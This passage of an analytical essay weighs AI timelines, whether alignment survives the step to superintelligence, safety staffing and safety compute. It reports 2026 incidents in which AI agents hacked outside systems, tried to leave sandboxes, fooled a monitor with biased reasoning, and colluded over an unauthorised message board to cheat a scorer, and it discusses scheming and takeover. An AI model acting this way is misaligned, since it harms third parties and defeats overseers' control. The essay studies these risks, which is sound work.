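Progress can speed up without becoming self-sustaining. The simple model assumes that doubling software efficiency doubles the amount of research. Cunningham and colleagues check this assumption with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so each doubling of effort has yielded about one doubling of efficiency. A doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must roughly double research effort, or increase it by about 15% per point.

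The actual increase seems to have been smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). Cunningham and colleagues think even this is an overestimate, but they also expect the effect of each point to be growing.

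By October 2026, the staff were reporting a twelvefold gain, about double the gain they had reported with an earlier model a few months before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If research output had actually doubled, that increase would have met the 15% condition unless the newer model scored more than about five points higher. METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence, and a person who writes code twelve times as fast may still have to wait for the same experiments. But the polls show how quickly an estimate based on older models could become outdated.

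Other data from inside the companies suggest that people remained essential. OpenAI estimated that its agents' success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. If failures were independent, an agent with a 46% success rate would complete ten such tasks in a row without help only about once in 2,400 attempts. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 35% of the time at launching them. Naam observes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of task OpenAI's agents can complete with 80% reliability grew much more slowly from June to October than popular forecasts implied. This is a good reason to distrust forecasts based only on tidy benchmarks, but a weaker reason to expect slow progress, because the estimated success rate on research tasks still doubled in seven months.

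### When the period might begin, and how long it might last

Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. The researcher Ege Erdil's median is 2040, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026. Erdil still gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. In February 2026, a simple model by Thomas Kwa, listed among METR's *Notes*, predicted 99% automation in about 2032.

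These forecasts are mainly about when the period begins, and a late start does not guarantee that it will be long. Kokotajlo warns that if developers stopped just before an intelligence explosion and resumed years later, they might have ten or a hundred times as much compute, so the explosion would go faster. But automation might also come late because experiments, data or some kinds of judgement are hard to replace, and those obstacles could then slow the step to superintelligence.

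The length of this period also depends on which kinds of work AI masters first. Kokotajlo complains that AI companies are automating their own jobs first. AI might therefore be able to do AI research long before it can do most other intellectual work, and the feedback loop could start before general AI exists. General AI might then appear in the middle of an intelligence explosion, with superintelligence soon after. Cunningham and colleagues describe another possibility, in which AI improves quickly at research with easily checked results but slowly at messier work. AI could then be superhuman at programming and mathematics for years without being general.

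If software progress stalled, better hardware could drive further advances. *Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes feedback loops in which AI systems design better chips and eventually run the whole manufacturing process. These loops might start more gradually but could still become very fast. The one that includes manufacturing would probably also spread power across more countries and industries than an explosion in software alone. A gap of many years is most plausible if progress has to wait for these slower loops, or if governments deliberately hold AI near the level of human experts. Kokotajlo's team proposes holding it there from the mid-2030s until about 2040.

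## Would alignment achieved in general AI survive the step to superintelligence?

The handoff plan works only if alignment carries over from each generation of AI to the next. If alignment held in general AI but failed in superintelligence, people would have built a trustworthy system that then produced a dangerous and far more powerful one. The outcome would depend mostly on the superintelligence, even though general AI had been aligned.

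The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied alignment for two decades, expects this step to go wrong. In *The Problem*, MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments intervene aggressively. Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, make a similar case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's thesis, which *IABIED Book Review* quotes in full, applies to any superintelligence built with methods and understanding like today's. MIRI does not say that alignment is impossible in principle.

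### A short stay near human level

MIRI doubts that AI would stay near human level for long. In about a year, Go programs went from never beating even the weakest professionals to never losing to the best. A later program, AlphaGo Zero, started with no knowledge of the game and surpassed every human player in three days. AI also has hardware advantages. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and a company can often give an AI ten times as much computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. At minimum, MIRI pictures superintelligence as a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as people. Every week, they could do nearly 200 years of thinking, though they would still have to wait for the results of experiments.

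Go is a favourable example for this argument, because every game has a clear result and takes almost no resources to play. Chess programs took decades to progress from amateur to world champion level. A longer period of near-human AI might also help a great deal. One commenter on the LessWrong version of *The Problem* thought that three years of it would make a takeover look about three times less likely. But MIRI's main argument concerns a difference between weak and strong systems that would remain even if developers had many years to prepare.

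### The first critical try

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers can learn from their failures until AI becomes able to kill everyone or stop people from changing its goals. After that, a serious failure may leave no chance to try again. Developers therefore have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", using methods they could test only on weaker systems. Experiments on those systems may teach them a great deal, but cannot test whether the methods still work once AI is that capable.

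One danger is scheming, since an AI that could not yet win a fight for power has good reason to behave well. The discussion of *A non review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes the book's online supplement, which describes a thought experiment about testing a colleague called Bob as mock dictator of a town before making him dictator of the country. The townspeople can watch Bob and throw him out, so his good behaviour reveals little about what he would do with an army.

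Alignment could also break down in an AI that has no secret plan. MIRI compares training to evolution, which gave people a taste for sweet and fatty food. That taste led them to nutritious meals until they learned to make junk food. Training might similarly give an AI goals that match its developers' wishes only while its options are limited. Developers who understand how it behaves today could therefore still mispredict what it would do with far more power.

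*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes a similar comparison with birth control, which lets people enjoy sex without the reproduction that evolution selected for. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* replies that people still want to have children. It says that a habit of following instructions would at least plausibly carry over to much more powerful AI by default, with ordinary training methods. Unlike evolution, developers can also notice a fault and change the training. But they can correct only the faults they notice, and some may not appear until an AI has new options.

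### Research that nobody can check

Developers hope that AI will help with this problem. According to *IABIED Paradigm Confusion and Overconfidence*, Yudkowsky and Soares reject both a modest plan, in which AI helps people find out whether another AI is aligned, and an ambitious one, in which AI does all the alignment work. MIRI also worries about who would judge the results, because it thinks very few experts can recognise a fatal flaw in an alignment proposal. It thinks their employer would have to let them reject every proposal at first, even while competitors promised quick success.

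The research could be wrong even without sabotage, so Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* treats failures of evaluation separately from scheming. For example, an honest AI might develop a theory of how goals change as a system becomes more intelligent. The theory might explain every existing experiment and persuade both human reviewers and other AI systems with similar training. But if it contained a mistaken assumption that mattered only above human level, the first evidence of the mistake would come from a superintelligence.

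Anthropic encountered a much smaller example of convincing but wrong reasoning in 2026, when several Claude models broke into outside companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but an error in the test setup had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software and got into a security company's database, while repeatedly writing in its reasoning that the internet was simulated. Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents in July and at first largely accepted this explanation.

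In September, Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic also replayed parts of the incident with stronger hints that the systems were real. The model mentioned more often that they might be, but it generally carried on and abandoned its original plan only when told outright that it was on the real internet. Anthropic did not find evidence that the model knew its reasoning was misleading.

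The same reasoning fooled an AI monitor. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's explanations, but about 50% when Anthropic removed them. This is a bad sign for plans in which AI systems check one another's research, though having some reviewers judge the evidence without seeing the author's argument may be a simple way to improve them. Anthropic corrected its conclusion within about six weeks because it could establish that the websites were real, but nobody could check a theory about superintelligence that directly without building a superintelligence.

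### Taking the step in small pieces

Lawfare's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists what happens before the first superhuman AI among the questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who has also worked on alignment at OpenAI, expects a great deal to happen. In the discussion of *A non review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he replaces the single Bob, who stands for AI, with a series of Bobs who start as interns and become managers, mayors and perhaps national leaders. Every one of them would have to hide its intentions perfectly, while still failing at other tasks, for the first disaster to come as a surprise. Barak thinks it much more likely that people would see a series of growing failures. They might ignore these failures, but they would then have missed many chances to act.

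Barak's argument is strong as long as deceptive AI makes mistakes. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is waiting for an opportunity to take over. If such a model would never give itself away, the chance is still 20% after 500 clean tests. If it would give itself away in 1% of tests, 500 clean results reduce the chance to about 1 in 600. MIRI expects deceptive systems to make fewer mistakes as they become more capable, and warns that training a model not to have suspicious thoughts may teach it to hide them.

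Another advantage of small steps is that each new system resembles one that people have already used, and the older system can help check it. But the risk accumulates with each step. If each of 20 steps has a 99% chance of preserving alignment, the chance that all of them do is 82%. At 95% per step, it is 36%. Twenty small steps are safer than one large step with a 50% chance of failure only if each small step has less than about a 3.4% chance of failure.

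Yudkowsky replies that even if progress is gradual, people must still cross from a world where they can learn from failures to one where "failure kills the observer". Another participant in the discussion asks why success with problems such as jailbreaking should predict whether an AI would try to take over once it could. Barak instead sees a long series of similar problems, each of which helps researchers prepare for the next. He understands the book's scenario to be that an alignment method works one day and fails completely after a single 16-hour run on 200,000 chips, and he does not believe this would happen.

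Barak is probably right that an alignment method is unlikely to fail abruptly after a little extra training. But the rewards for misbehaviour can change more abruptly than the AI does. A small increase in ability might turn a hopeless takeover attempt into one that would probably succeed.

Some optimists agree that present methods are inadequate. In *Situational Awareness*' chapter "IIIc. Superalignment", a former member of OpenAI's alignment team wrote in 2024 that those methods would not work on superhuman systems. He still expected developers to muddle through, partly because much useful experimental work had not yet been done.

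### If one superintelligence is unaligned

Alignment might fail in one superintelligence without ending in disaster. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, Barak argues that the damage an unaligned system can do depends on its power relative to others. For example, North Korea, which probably has more than 50 nuclear weapons, might have ruled the world with its present technology 200 years ago, but today other countries can contain it. Barak thinks that aligned superintelligences with much more computing power than unaligned ones would discover dangerous technologies first and have time to prepare defences. He does not think this would rule out enormous harm.

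This argument requires most of the powerful systems to be aligned. Barak accepts that if all the AI systems running the world's infrastructure turned malicious at once, they could cause damage as severe as extinction. AI companies use many of the same training methods, so their systems might have the same faults. MIRI expects any superintelligence built with those methods to have the wrong goals, in which case having several would offer little protection. Barak's argument is much stronger for an isolated failure, such as one reckless company releasing an unaligned system when most others are aligned.

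Barak also doubts that companies can first build an "AI scientist", have it solve alignment, and only then release powerful AI. AI improves unevenly and companies release it as they go, so he expects no clear period when AI can do expert safety research but is not yet in wide use. This broadly fits what happened in 2026, when many businesses were already using Claude models while Claude was still taking over Anthropic's own research.

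Barak also does not expect one brilliant discovery to make AI safe. Good security needs many layers of protection, and people adopt them slowly. Researchers knew of weaknesses in MD5, a method for verifying digital data, in 1996. Practical attacks emerged in 2004, yet many systems still used MD5 in 2020. If a trustworthy AI inside one company found a better alignment method, other companies might take years to adopt it.

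This is an argument against handing off alignment as a research problem for one company's AI to solve. It is a weaker argument against Greenblatt and Stastny's version, in which the AI would also deal with reckless rivals and other outside dangers. But their AI would still have to work in a world already full of powerful systems it had not trained.

### What the 2026 incidents show

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that got stuck on very difficult cybersecurity exercises, then started communicating without permission and cooperating to cheat. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and those 198 made up 93% of the exercises the agents discussed with one another. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents used their unauthorised message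 board between 7 and 13 July. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, most often to learn how to fool the automatic scorer, but the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people.

Some agents refused to take part in the attack on ethical grounds. Another had doubts about running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead after a fellow agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. Nearly all the activity came from a single OpenAI model, so the many copies were not independent checks on one another.

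The incident supports Barak's expectation that people will see serious failures before AI can take over the world. The agents were also far from perfect schemers, since some spent days trying to get past a scoring rule that OpenAI's version of the exercise did not include.

OpenAI's response to the early signs was less reassuring. One of its teams noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the message board. *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, a blog post by thezvi, argues that better safeguards will not be enough as models improve, and that developers do not yet know how to fix the training that produces such behaviour.

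OpenAI found that complicated forms of cheating became more common during one of the training runs behind the main model. The training also rewarded some of the cheating, so the increase does not show that greater capability by itself makes AI less aligned. OpenAI had also left out many of its usual protections. In a later test, the ordinary ChatGPT setup could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. The incident therefore shows how a model behaved in unusually permissive conditions, but it is much weaker evidence of how often released models would do the same.

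Anthropic's September assessment compares several models in simulated hacking exercises that they could not complete within the rules, and in other tasks that tempted them to leave a sandbox, an isolated computer environment.

| Claude model | Runs with a severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
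| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

These results show no simple relationship between capability and alignment. Mythos 5.1 was the most capable model in the comparison, yet it never tried to leave the sandbox and was much less harmful than Mythos 5 in the hacking exercise.

Training choices probably explain part of the difference. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 on tasks that rewarded it for stopping when it met a legitimate obstacle. It released a version trained without those tasks, partly because employees found that version more useful. In a later experiment, Anthropic scored models for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better. The released Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1, and a version with more alignment training averaged about 2.8.

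It is encouraging that a change in training made such a difference. But Anthropic's pre-release tests had found only a small decline in alignment, within the range it had seen between earlier training runs. Anthropic discovered how serious the problem was only after the model had attacked real systems.

The newer models' scores may also be misleading. In the simulated hacking exercise, they took severely harmful actions only after correctly saying that their surroundings were simulated. A model might behave well because it is aligned or because it has recognised a test. The error that left models online does not explain all the unauthorised actions. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in a separate test where it had internet access by design.

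Anthropic found no sign in its own incidents that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. The failures are good evidence that training can produce reckless AI and that developers can miss it, but much weaker evidence about what an AI would do if it could take over.

### Do errors shrink or grow?

The main disagreement is over whether alignment errors grow from one generation of AI to the next or shrink, as they would inside Greenblatt and Stastny's basin. Barak thinks the tendency to pursue misaligned goals covertly could grow or shrink, but expects people to be able to observe which is happening well before superintelligence.

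Better scores on familiar tests would be weak evidence, because developers can train models to pass them. Improvement on a fault that nobody was targeting would be more informative, and Anthropic has one example. Average biased-reasoning scores fell from about 4.5 to 5.9 in Claude models up to Opus 4.8 to about 1.7 in Opus 5 and 1.6 in Mythos 5.1, although Anthropic had not been tracking the problem closely. The decline was not steady, as the average rose from about 2.4 in Mythos Preview to 4 in Mythos 5 before falling again. People were also still directing the training, so these figures do not show what would happen if AI systems aligned their successors by themselves.

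A better experiment would let each generation of models do most of the work of aligning the next, while people kept some tests secret from all of them. Errors would appear to be shrinking if each generation showed fewer faults on the secret tests than the one before, and if models behaved as well in settings that seemed unmonitored as in monitored ones. Errors would appear to be growing if each generation passed its tests but caused worse problems in use than the one before.

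Critics of Barak's view might require more evidence. One participant in the discussion said they would change their expectations substantially if models almost never failed safety tests they were capable of passing, or if humans fully understood GPT-2 Small, a tiny language model from 2019. Another warned that researchers who aim for zero failures may mistake lower failure rates for progress on the underlying problem.

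These measurements would still come from systems that could not take over. To learn what a model would do if it could take over, researchers would probably need to read its intentions from its internal workings. Anthropic tried this with Mythos 5 and got only weak evidence about what the model believed, even though the company had a full record of the incident and could replay parts of it repeatedly.

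## How much do the number and placement of alignment researchers matter?

Few people do this kind of research. In September 2025, organisations known to work on AI safety employed the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time staff. About 600 did technical work, such as testing models or studying their internal workings, and about 500 worked on policy, governance or advocacy. A similar count in 2022 found 300 technical staff and 100 others.

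These totals depend heavily on what counts as an AI safety organisation. The 2025 list included 115 organisations, with 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, but it left out many university groups and Chinese institutes. It also undercounted at least one centre, according to a researcher there who thought the right number was about 18 rather than the ten listed. The list overcounted other groups. It included 25 people at a Cambridge institute where only perhaps a quarter worked on the governance of very advanced AI.

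The number of technical staff grew by about 21% a year between 2010 and 2025, doubling every 3.6 years. At that rate there would be about 750 by late 2026. The total grew faster between 2022 and 2025, but part of that rise may reflect a longer list rather than actual growth.

Far more people work on AI capabilities than on alignment, though estimates are rough. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later wrote *Situational Awareness*, guessed in 2023 that 100,000 people worldwide were working on machine-learning capabilities and 300 on alignment. Published safety research is growing quickly, however. Leading machine-learning conferences accepted over 100 times as many safety papers in 2026 as in 2019, and safety's share of all accepted papers rose more than 25-fold. But conference papers are a poor guide to the work that companies keep secret.

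Many people who worry about AI work on something other than AI safety. More than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed the July 2026 letter on pacing (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). That is more than the 2025 count of people in the whole field of AI safety.

### Why people and time are not interchangeable

Some research is easy to divide among teams, such as testing a model for unrelated faults, but other research has to happen in order. To find out whether an alignment method still works on a stronger model, researchers must develop the method, wait for the stronger model, and work out what went wrong before they can try again.

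If a project would take one researcher 12 months, and only eight months of the work can be divided among several people, eight researchers could finish it in five months. Sixteen would need four and a half months, and no number of researchers could finish it in less than four.

Larger teams also duplicate work, compete for the same chips and need more supervision. A simple formula allows for these losses:

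output = people^0.5 × years

With 600 people and three years, output is about 73. Doubling the staff to 1,200 raises it to 104, or 1.4 times as much. Doubling the time to six years instead doubles output to 147. The field would need 2,400 people to match that in three years.

The exponent of 0.5 is only an illustration. With an exponent of 0.7, doubling the staff would give 1.6 times the output, and with an exponent of 1, a given percentage increase in staff would help as much as the same percentage increase in time. With any exponent well below 1, output grows much more slowly than staff. At 0.5, a 21% increase in staff raises yearly output by 10%. Adding 100 people to a field of 600 raises it by 8%, about as much as extending a two-year period by two months. So 100 new researchers would do slightly more for alignment than a six-week delay across the whole industry, although a delay would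 also give more time to legislators and everyone else.

The formula treats all researchers as equally good, which is a serious simplification. If MIRI is right that very few experts can recognise a fatal flaw in an alignment proposal, adding a thousand researchers might mainly give those few more proposals to review.

### When is the work worth most?

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014), the philosopher Toby Ord considered how the value of work on existential risk depends on when people do it. He thought the main reason to wait was that people are "nearsighted" about the future. Someone might spend ten years trying to make self-improving AI safe, then learn that another risk was more important, or that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway. He thought specific research in 2014 could quite plausibly have less than a tenth of the value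 it would have later.

Other work is worth more when done early. A movement heading in the wrong direction benefits most from changing course soon, and people who acquire skills early can use them for longer. Recruitment can also compound, because recruits bring in more recruits. Ord thought an hour spent early on building a movement could well produce a hundred hours of work later. He also warned that a movement growing too fast might lose its values or collapse.

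Another reason to start early is that some research has many steps that depend on earlier ones. Ord was least certain about this reason, because business examples suggested that a head start of a couple of years might be enough. He also made exceptions for early research that showed whether a risk was real, or that made the subject respectable enough to attract mainstream academics.

He therefore recommended spending about a decade on setting direction and building the field, with more direct research in the decades after that. He relied on a survey in which the median expert gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040. His decade ended in 2024, and the leading companies now expect to hand AI research over to AI systems in 2027 or 2028. If they are right, little time is left for the direct research he wanted to postpone. Nearsightedness is also a much weaker objection now that researchers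 can study real models that cheat and break into computers. Recruitment has lost some of its advantage, since a student who starts a four-year doctorate today may finish it after the handoff.

AI that does research changes the calculation again. Suppose people complete ten units of alignment research before handing the work over to AI systems, which then complete 100. Ten per cent more human research would add one unit, whereas making the AI systems ten per cent better at alignment research would add ten. But the AI systems' research is useful only if they are trustworthy, which people have to establish before the handoff. This favours human work that prepares for the handoff, such as developing ways to detect scheming and to judge research that has no clear right answer. AI systems may also replace many human researchers on work that is easy to divide, which would leave experiments and human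 decisions as the slowest parts.

The companies' dates could easily be wrong. Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that nobody knows when AI will transform the world and that people should plan for a wide range of dates. A new recruit might produce one unit of research a year by starting now, or three units a year after three years of study. If AI takes over the work in two years, starting now yields two units and studying first yields none. If it takes over in 14 years, starting now yields 14 units and studying first yields 33. If the two dates are equally likely, studying first yields about twice as much on average but has a 50% chance of yielding nothing.

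One person has to choose between starting alignment research now and starting later, but a field can have some people do each. It may make sense for more people to start now than the averages suggest, because if AI arrives early, fewer people will have had time to help and each unit of research may matter more.

### Preparing before AI research accelerates

Joshua Clymer applies similar reasoning to AI developers in *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (2025). He recommends that a responsible developer spend most of its safety resources on preparation until AI considerably speeds up AI research. His priorities are raising awareness of the risks, getting ready to use AI for safety research, and improving security.

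Each of these would be hard to arrange quickly in an emergency. A government that first hears about an intelligence explosion while it is happening will probably not respond well. A company that has never used AI for safety research will not know which results to trust. And anyone who steals the company's best model can use it to catch up, which could wipe out any time the company had set aside for safety.

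The preparation period may already be over for the leading companies, since METR found in October 2026 that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's progress considerably. Awareness of the risks had risen sharply by then, but readiness to use AI for safety research looked less encouraging, because OpenAI's Astra model did consistently worse on safety tasks than on capabilities tasks.

More controversially, Clymer also advises the developer to scale up its capabilities aggressively until AI research accelerates. A company at the frontier has the strongest models to study, more influence over governments and rivals, and possibly a lead that it can later use to work on safety. A careful company that falls far behind may have little say over what happens.

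Under the formula for people and time, the field needs 78% more researchers to get the same amount done if aggressive scaling shortens the period before general AI from four years to three. The lead may also be smaller than the company hopes. If the company moves six months faster and its rivals respond by moving four months faster, it gains two months of lead while everyone loses at least four months of preparation. Amodei acknowledges part of this problem, writing that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

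The advice also requires a company to stop racing at the right moment. That moment may be hard to recognise, since METR could estimate the speed-up at Anthropic only after 11 weeks with internal data. When it comes, the company will have investors, customers and staff who joined because it was growing fast. Several companies can also follow the same advice at once, each believing it is the responsible one. Clymer's advice on preparation does not depend on racing, since a company could prepare just as hard while scaling more slowly, although it might have weaker models to practise on.

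### The case for working inside

Alignment researchers at frontier companies can study the strongest models before anyone else, and they have the compute to train and test them. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* adds that insiders learn how developers build and release models, including the internal politics. That knowledge can help them choose better projects even if they later leave.

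Some jobs exist only inside AI companies. Joe Carlsmith, for example, left Open Philanthropy in 2025 to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models (Carlsmith 2025, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*). If people come to rely on AI advisers for major decisions, a few people in such jobs could have more influence than a much larger group writing about the same questions elsewhere. Ryan Greenblatt's "Plan D" relies on a small team inside a company that is otherwise unwilling to do much about safety.

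Placing alignment researchers inside an AI company is not enough if their warnings do not reach the people in charge. With more researchers, OpenAI might have noticed its agents' unauthorised messages sooner, but someone still had to tell people with the authority to stop the agents.

In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours argues that a job at such a company is the best option for some of its readers, but that some of these jobs could be extremely harmful. It also warns that working there can make it harder to think objectively about the risks, and advises people to be willing to leave.

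### The resignations of 2026

Jacob Coxon, who was not an alignment researcher, left in September 2026 after three years working on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Nolan reports that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not fully grasped the stakes, and that Anthropic's staff had but were racing anyway because they trusted no rival to be as careful.

Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months and left before any of his shares vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). This made it harder to dismiss his warning as an attempt to raise the company's value, though he still had equity in OpenAI. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* notes that he told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors. He complained that pressure to win would eventually force companies to cut corners.

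His resignation had an unusually large effect for someone so junior. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that the leaders of rival companies agreed within days that it was time to slow down. He could hardly have achieved this by staying in his job. But the Hugging Face attack and the July letter had already made the leaders more receptive, and earlier researchers who resigned with similar warnings had much less effect.

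Coxon also had help from people who stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him that AI could kill everyone, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that worry was greater among more senior employees. If everyone who shared these fears had already left, a company could more easily have portrayed Coxon as an eccentric. The episode is therefore good evidence that a resignation can matter, but weaker evidence that most worried employees should resign.

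David Robinson's departure from OpenAI about a month later involved a different trade-off. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* reports that Robinson had spent three and a half years there, helped draft its framework for dangerous capabilities and overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches. He objected to the company's habit of releasing systems and then strengthening safeguards when problems appeared. He wanted precautions closer to those of nuclear power and aviation.

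OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and that it was working more with outside evaluators. Whoever replaced Robinson would have to decide how frankly to describe the next model's faults, so his departure could make OpenAI's reports worse even if his criticism was right. Others had resigned publicly before him, and in an essay that Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes at length, he called such resignations "something of a cliché". A tenth public resignation will probably attract less attention than the first, even though losing another experienced safety researcher may hurt the company more by then.

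### Would it be better if safety researchers left?

*If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) is an October appeal to safety researchers from Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. He concedes that insiders have far more information and resources than the public, but he thinks their work is not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also says he played down the risks for years so that he could keep doing research he loved. He says he is not judging those who stay, but he asks them to reflect honestly on whether they want to be part of an effort that may end in catastrophe.

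Researchers who leave could join LawZero, the non-profit Bengio founded in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to it in October 2026. Bengio has a stake in whether researchers leave, because LawZero needs staff. But LawZero also makes his proposal more practical, since researchers who leave need compute and colleagues to remain useful.

A rough calculation shows how much an alignment researcher would have to speed up AI to cancel out the benefit of their own work. Suppose general AI is three years away, and a company with 100 alignment researchers does a third of the field's useful research. Under the square-root formula, one more researcher there raises the field's output by about 0.17%, equivalent to about two extra days of work by the whole field. Hiring that person does harm overall if it also brings general AI forward by more than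 about two days. For comparison, if a company with 3,000 employees brought general AI forward by a year, the average employee would account for about three hours of that.

On these numbers, a safety researcher would have to speed up AI about 15 times as much as the average employee before their work did more harm than good. That is possible, because a method that makes models more obedient can also make them much more profitable, but the condition is hard to meet. People in pretraining can't use this calculation to justify staying, since their work speeds up AI without adding to alignment research. The calculation also assumes that the company acts on what its safety researchers find, and much of Bengio's doubt is about whether it would.

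Amodei gives another reason to work for a careful company, which is that competition for staff spreads good practice. Rivals take more interest in a safety practice when candidates turn them down for lacking it. But this works only because some people refuse to work for some companies, so employees who resign and explain why could apply the same pressure. Amodei thinks the effect is stronger when the careful company leads but persists when it falls behind. If so, a company could give up some of its lead and still influence its rivals.

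Researchers can also move to organisations that inspect the companies from outside. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) argues that governments are unlikely to restrain AI companies while nobody outside can see what the companies are doing, and that an intelligence explosion could happen inside one of them without the public ever knowing. Benton thinks even holding progress at its present pace could be a win, and he hopes to show that independent checks are possible.

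Outside evaluators have no product launch to protect, but they depend on the companies for access. A company can also limit what evaluators publish, as Anthropic did with its redactions to METR's study. Former employees like Benton may at least know what access to ask for.

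## How much does the share of compute given to safety matter?

Safety work uses compute in three ways. Researchers train and test models to see which alignment methods work. AI systems can do alignment research themselves, and running them takes compute. A company also needs extra compute to train and operate its ordinary models safely, for example by having one AI monitor another.

Experiments tend to be the bottleneck while people still come up with most of the ideas, because a researcher can spend an afternoon thinking up a test that needs hundreds of chips for a week. Once AI agents can also propose and test ideas, a company can turn compute directly into research, but it may then run short of good ways to measure success. Operating safely starts to take substantial resources when models are capable enough to do damage during their own training.

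OpenAI reached that stage in 2026. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that its new monitoring system uses compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute it covers. (Inference is running a model, as opposed to training it.) Monitoring therefore takes much less than 20% of OpenAI's total compute. If the monitored work took 30% of the total, monitoring would take another 6%. OpenAI said it would not bill customers for this, according to *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). More chips would not have removed every delay, because a significant number of jobs involving the Astra model stayed on hold until engineers could move them to more secure systems. Safety and alignment work had priority.

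### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI made the best-known promise of compute for safety in July 2023. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team that would try to solve the alignment of superintelligence within four years, led by Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, and Jan Leike. The team planned to build a roughly human-level AI alignment researcher, then run it on vast amounts of compute. OpenAI said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over those four years.

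The promise was smaller than it sounded because it covered only compute that OpenAI had already secured. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute when it makes such a promise, and its supply grows 2.5-fold a year. In the fourth year it has about 1,560 units. Safety would get 1.3% of that year's compute if the company had promised 20 units every year, or 0.3% if it had promised 20 units in total, spread evenly over the four years.

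*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) draws on about six sources, one of whom said OpenAI never told the team which of these it meant. All of them said the team never got close to 20%. It received a much smaller amount from a budget that OpenAI reviewed every quarter, and executives routinely refused its requests for more between reviews. One source said the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas. Five said the problem grew worse after Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, though another said it had existed from the start. Sutskever had apparently been the only member with enough influence to get the team more chips. In May 2024 Leike resigned, complaining that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after announcing it.

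OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. It later told US senators that the pledge had always covered safety work across the company and that it was still keeping it. The original announcement partly supports this, since it called the team OpenAI's "chief basic research bet" but said OpenAI expected many other teams to contribute. Read literally, the pledge also runs until July 2027. But if the team at the centre of the plan couldn't get chips, OpenAI was not treating the pledge as most readers would have understood it. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI kept the pledge, because it never said how it would count the 20%.

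### What companies disclose now

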